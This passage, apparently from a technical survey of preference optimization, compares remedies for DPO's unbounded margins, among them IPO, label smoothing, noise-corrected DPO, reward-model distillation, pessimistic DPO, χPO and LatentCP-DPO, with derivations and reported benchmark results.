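We can prove this for a tabular policy by writing each loss as a sum with one term per pair. Each term depends only on that pair's margin h, the margin of the response that the label favours. The term is strictly convex in h under both losses, with its only minimum at ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β under label smoothing and at 1/(2τ) under IPO. Because no response belongs to two pairs, a tabular policy can set every margin independently, so it minimizes the whole sum exactly when every margin minimizes its own term. If the two minima are at the same margin, the same policies minimize both losses.

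With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the matching value of τ is about 0.23. At that value, the two methods make the same error when the label is wrong and leave the probabilities of unseen responses equally unconstrained.

A developer can also get a finite margin by keeping the Bradley–Terry model and lowering the target from 100% to 90%, as smoothed DPO does, so IPO's finite margin is not evidence against the model. Experiments that compare IPO with ordinary DPO change both the target and the shape of the loss, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes. To credit IPO's gain to dropping Bradley–Terry, a researcher would have to compare IPO with smoothed DPO at matched settings.

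The two methods do differ when a pair has several labels. The table gives the best margin at β = 1 under the matched settings above.

| Share of labels for y | DPO | Smoothed DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.20 | 2.20 |

With unlimited labels on the example pair, smoothed DPO predicts that 74% of annotators prefer y when 80% do. The bias remains because ε does not shrink as labels accumulate.

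Label smoothing and IPO also differ when pairs share responses. Suppose one label ranks a above b and another ranks b above c. At the matched settings, both methods put a total margin of 4.39 between a and c. If a third label then ranks a above c, the margin falls to 3.27 under label smoothing and to 2.93 under IPO. Fisch and colleagues criticize IPO for this because a label that confirms the ordering should not reduce the margin. Smoothed DPO has the same fault in this example, though its margin falls less.

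IPO and smoothed DPO differ most in how strongly they pull the margin towards the target. If the margin has overshot to 10, the slope of IPO's loss is 15.6 and that of the smoothed loss is 0.1. IPO could therefore restrain a long training run much better than smoothed DPO, even though the two have the same optimum.

### Noise correction moves the target the other way

Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the fit, and they propose a loss that corrects for wrong labels instead. Write L(Δ) for DPO's loss −log σ(Δ). If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the corrected loss is

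[ (1 − ε) L(Δ) − ε L(−Δ) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random errors, this equals DPO's loss on the correct label. But since L(−Δ) = L(Δ) + Δ, the corrected loss on a single label simplifies to

L(Δ) − Δ · ε/(1 − 2ε).

The second term falls without limit as the gap grows, so the loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.1, the slope of the loss corresponds to a target preference of 112.5%, which no gap can reach. Under gradient flow, the gap grows at a rate of at least 0.125 and passes 12.5 by t = 100, compared with 4.6 for DPO at the same time.

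Smoothing and correction are inverse operations. Smoothing replaces the share of labels p̂ with (1 − 2ε)p̂ + ε, which is closer to 50%, and correction replaces it with (p̂ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is further from 50%. Which is appropriate depends on why people disagree. If the 20% who prefer y′ are mistaken, everyone's true preference is the same, and the corrected loss with ε = 0.2 correctly gives an infinite gap even with unlimited labels. If they have different tastes, the correct gap is ln 4, and correction removes real information.

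The main experiment in *Provably Robust DPO* fits the first case. The task was to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier chose the better review in each of 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers then flipped 40% of the labels at random, so every label that disagreed with the classifier was an error. They trained GPT-2 Large for 1,000 steps and scored its reviews with the same classifier.

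| Training method | Average reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, labels not flipped | 0.99 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Smoothed DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The loss that behaves worst on a single label scored best, and two losses with finite optima scored worst. This doesn't contradict the algebra, because the researchers built up to six pairs from four reviews of each film and the model shares parameters across films, so correct labels could outweigh wrong ones. The score also rewards a policy for moving as far as possible towards positive reviews, and smoothing at a rate of 0.4 would limit the policy by setting a target gap of only 0.41. Smoothed DPO and IPO scored almost the same, as the equivalence would suggest, though their settings were probably not matched.

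A second test used Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true error rate was unknown. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The model's win rate improved by 51.2% with noise correction, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for noise correction, then used the same value for smoothing, so the comparison favours their own method.

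Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that the corrected loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as DPO with clean labels, which is 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. They assume a limit on the size of the model's parameters, and the gaps stay finite because of this assumption, not because of the loss.

### More labels and graded targets

Collecting more labels improves p̂ itself. The gap is still infinite whenever the annotators all agree, but a standard statistical correction, adding half a vote to each side, makes it finite. A single vote for y then counts as 1.5 votes out of 2, or 75%, which gives a gap of 1.10. Five votes out of five give a gap of 2.40. Unlike smoothing at a fixed rate, this correction shrinks as labels accumulate, so the prediction for the example pair converges to 80%.

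Additional labels are expensive, but many datasets already contain scores. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* uses them to set a different target for each pair. The target preference is σ(γm), where m is the difference between the two responses' scores and γ is a constant tuned on validation data. The best gap is then γm, which is finite. The target equals p* only if γm equals the log-odds of p*, so this method relies on the Bradley–Terry model more heavily than DPO does.

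The researchers trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback and SHP. The table gives the models' MT-Bench scores.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Graded targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On SHP, DPO made the 7B model worse than before preference training, while graded targets improved it. The choice model and the form of the loss were the same in both runs, so the gain must come from the targets. This supports the diagnosis that the labels are at fault, although scores contain information that no single label has. A finite gap was not enough when every pair had the same target, as in IPO, which scored 6.50 with the 7B model on UltraFeedback, below both DPO and the starting model.

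Neither approach constrains unseen responses. In the two-word language described earlier, even fitting the exact population gap of ln 4 moves half the probability to "b b b".

### Distilling a reward model

If a dataset has no scores, a reward model can supply them. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model r on the preference data and then train the policy to reproduce its score differences. The distillation loss is

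E[ ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − βh )² ].

The loss is lowest where the policy's gap βh equals the difference between the two scores. A reward model gives every response a finite score, so this gap is finite. IPO is the special case with β = 2τ in which the preferred response always scores 1 and the other always scores 0.

The reward model determines how close the gap comes to ln 4. If the model has learned from similar pairs that about 80% of people prefer y, the policy gets the right gap even when this pair's own label is wrong. If it has memorized the label, the policy gets a large gap in favor of whichever response was labelled as preferred. On disjoint pairs, a tabular reward model trained without regularization has no finite optimum either, so its scores depend on when training stops. The advantage of distillation is that a developer can regularize the reward model, stop its training early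 or choose a larger one without changing the policy.

Distillation also works on unlabelled pairs, so a developer can sample new responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward model and add them to the training data. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises the distillation loss also solves the RLHF objective for that reward model, whether or not preferences follow Bradley–Terry. With a realistic number of pairs, the loss still leaves most responses unconstrained.

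### Pessimistic DPO

The same paper proposes a second method, pessimistic DPO, which keeps the original labels and adds a penalty:

DPO loss + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This KL divergence reverses the order of the policies in the RLHF objective, so it averages over responses from the reference policy. As the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, the divergence grows without limit, in proportion to the margin. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can fall by no more than that, so beyond some margin the penalty must exceed the reduction in loss.

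Fisch and colleagues estimate the gap by computing the penalty only on the recorded responses and holding the preferred response's probability fixed. The gap is then ln(α − 1), where α = β/γ must exceed 1. Label smoothing gives the same gap at ε = γ/β, so its size again depends on a setting, not on p*.

For a tabular policy with one pair, the full penalty also keeps every response outside the pair at its original probability. Raising the parameter of such a response leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so at the optimum the penalty must have zero slope with respect to that parameter, which happens only if π(y) = π_ref(y). Training therefore only moves probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. If both start at 10% and β = γ = 1, the preferred response ends at 18.3% and the rejected one at 1.7%, with a gap of 2.4. At γ = 0.01, the highest value in the paper's main experiments,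 the gap is 6.9, which is finite but implies that 99.9% of annotators agree.

Shared parameters weaken this protection. In the two-word language with β = γ = 1, the probability of the preferred response "a a b" falls from 12.5% to 8.8%, while that of "b b b" rises from 12.5% to 24%. Label smoothing at ε = 0.1, which has no penalty, leaves the preferred response with 0.9%. Fisch and colleagues found that the penalty in their language models slowed both the fall in the probability of preferred responses and the drift from the reference policy.

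### The summarization test

Fisch and colleagues compared these methods on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on human preferences and used it as an oracle, first to relabel all the pairs and later to score the policies. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained each policy for a little more than five passes through its training set, and tried seven regularization strengths each for DPO and IPO.

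Another experiment used an ensemble of five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. The policy was trained to match whichever reward model it already agreed with most, with the pessimistic penalty added.

When the longer summary won in at most half of the pairs, all the distillation methods scored significantly higher than both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best, again significantly ahead of DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO, which trains on the labels directly, had no advantage over the distillation methods.

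IPO and pessimistic DPO both have finite optima, so a finite optimum cannot explain why distillation did better. It more likely did better because the reward model's scores reflect how much better one summary is than the other. But the test does not show that distillation removes sampling noise. If the oracle always chose the summary it scored higher, its choices were not random, and only the selection of pairs was biased.

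The gains were small without that bias. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while distillation from one reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### Chi-squared regularization

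Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that a KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy near responses for which the data are informative. They add the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (z − 1)² over responses from the reference policy, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y).

Suppose a policy moves half of its probability to a response that the reference policy generates once in a million samples. The KL divergence in pessimistic DPO rises to 0.69, the KL divergence in the RLHF objective rises to 6.2, and the chi-squared divergence rises to about 125,000.

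The RLHF objective with both a KL and a chi-squared penalty has a solution in which the reward of y is β(z + log z), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO's implied reward has only the logarithm. Putting the new reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the loss of chi-squared preference optimization (χPO):

−log σ( clip[ β(z + log z) − β(z′ + log z′) ] ),

where z′ is the ratio for the rejected response. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the clip limits the gap to the range from −2R to 2R.

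With a single label per pair, only the clip keeps the gap finite. Without it, the loss would keep falling as z′ went to zero, just as in DPO. The clip makes any gap of at least 2R optimal. In the running example, R must be at least ln 4. If R is exactly ln 4, training stops at a gap of 2.77 and a predicted preference of 94%. With unlimited labels, the gap would settle at the correct ln 4, which lies inside the clip.

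The new penalty matters more for rare responses. With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL regularization alone. For R/β = 10, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues show the effect in an example with four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a₀ a probability of one half, a₁ and a₂ 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for a₀, 1 for a₁, and 0 for a₂ and a₃. The chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data does not shrink to zero as n grows. When neither appears, training cannot distinguish the true rewards from false ones in which the rewards of a₁ and a₂ are swapped. The table shows what happens with n = 100 and β = 0.1 if training settles on the false rewards.

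| Policy | a₀ | a₂ | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO gives most of its probability to a worthless response that no annotator compared, and makes a₀ less likely than it was before training. A larger β helps, and at β = 0.2 DPO's average reward is 0.42. But Huang and colleagues show that even with the best β for each n, DPO approaches the reward of a₀ exponentially more slowly than χPO. The Bradley–Terry model holds in this example, and more labels on the recorded pairs would not reveal which rewards are correct, so the failure fits the third diagnosis.

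They also prove that adding a penalty like the one in pessimistic DPO does not help here. The policy class contains only two policies, one for each set of rewards. Since the reference policy makes a₁ and a₂ equally likely, the penalty is the same for both policies and cannot favour the better one. Pessimistic DPO has a guarantee for convex classes, which include every mixture of their members, but language models do not form a convex class.

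The guarantee for χPO does not need convexity. It compares the trained policy with any other policy π*, and the shortfall in average reward is at most proportional to

V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C is the average of π*/π_ref over responses from π*. C is 2 for a policy that always chooses a₀ and 2n for one that always chooses a₁. The bound is therefore useful for a₀ but not for a₁, about which the data contain almost no information. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class, even when the aim is only to match a₀.

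V limits the implied reward gap between any two responses for every policy in the class, which excludes policies that move most of their probability to very rare responses. The loss does not enforce this limit, because the clip applies only to recorded pairs. A policy can still make both recorded responses unlikely while keeping the same clipped gap, so in a language model χPO's protection depends on how far the model's structure limits the probabilities of unseen responses. The factor e^(2R), which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, becomes infinite for unanimous preferences, so the guarantee does not cover Azar and colleagues' original example.

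### Newer pessimistic methods

More recent methods estimate which preferences are uncertain. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a first policy on part of the labelled data and uses another part to measure how improbable real labels are under that policy. From these measurements, it derives a set of plausible verdicts for each new, unlabelled pair. It then trains the final policy to maximize its expected log-likelihood in the worst case these sets allow.

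If the only plausible verdict on a pair is that y wins, the loss is

−log σ(Δ) + ε · max(Δ, 0),

where the developer's settings determine ε. For positive gaps, this is exactly the label-smoothing loss, because log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ. When ε is below one half, the best gap is again ln((1 − ε)/ε). If both verdicts are plausible, the best gap is zero. The method therefore decides which pairs deserve a gap, but every pair that gets one has a gap of the same size. At ε = 0.1, the example pair would get a gap of 0 or 2.2 in either direction, never 1.39.

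Liu and colleagues prove that this bias can persist however many unlabelled pairs they add if the set of labels used for calibration does not grow. They tested a version for rankings of six responses on Qwen3-8B. The trained model ordered pairs correctly 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for DPO. At the same requested coverage, its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller on average, making its predictions slightly more informative.

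They describe two other approaches in their review of related work. Kim and colleagues' 2025 method uses the worst case over all preference probabilities within a given chi-squared distance of an estimate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the 2026 paper that found that DPO's win rate fell after several passes, uses an ensemble of policies.

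### The remedies compared

The table shows each remedy applied to the pair with p* = 0.8. The third column assumes one label and a tabular policy, and the fourth also shows what happens as labels accumulate.

| Remedy | What it changes | Finite gap? | Recovers p*? | Constrains unseen responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Squared loss with a fixed target margin | Yes | Not from one label; yes with many, through a linear link | No |
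| Label smoothing | Target of 1 − ε instead of 1 | Yes | No; the prediction settles at 74% for ε = 0.1 | No |
| Noise-corrected DPO | Target beyond 100% | No | No; with many labels it recovers the preference without errors, if ε is right | No |
| Several labels per pair | Empirical preference p̂ | Only if annotators disagree, or with added half-votes | Yes, as labels accumulate | No |
| Graded targets | Target set from scores | Yes | Only if the scores and their scale are right | No |
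| Reward-model distillation | Target set by a reward model | Yes | Only if the reward model has learned it | Only through added pairs |
| Pessimistic DPO | Penalty on leaving the reference policy | Yes | No | Yes, but less so with shared parameters |
| χPO | Stronger regularization and a clipped gap | Yes, because of the clip | Not from one label; yes with many | Only if the policy class limits probability ratios |
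| LatentCP-DPO | Target set by plausible verdicts | Yes | No | Only through added pairs |
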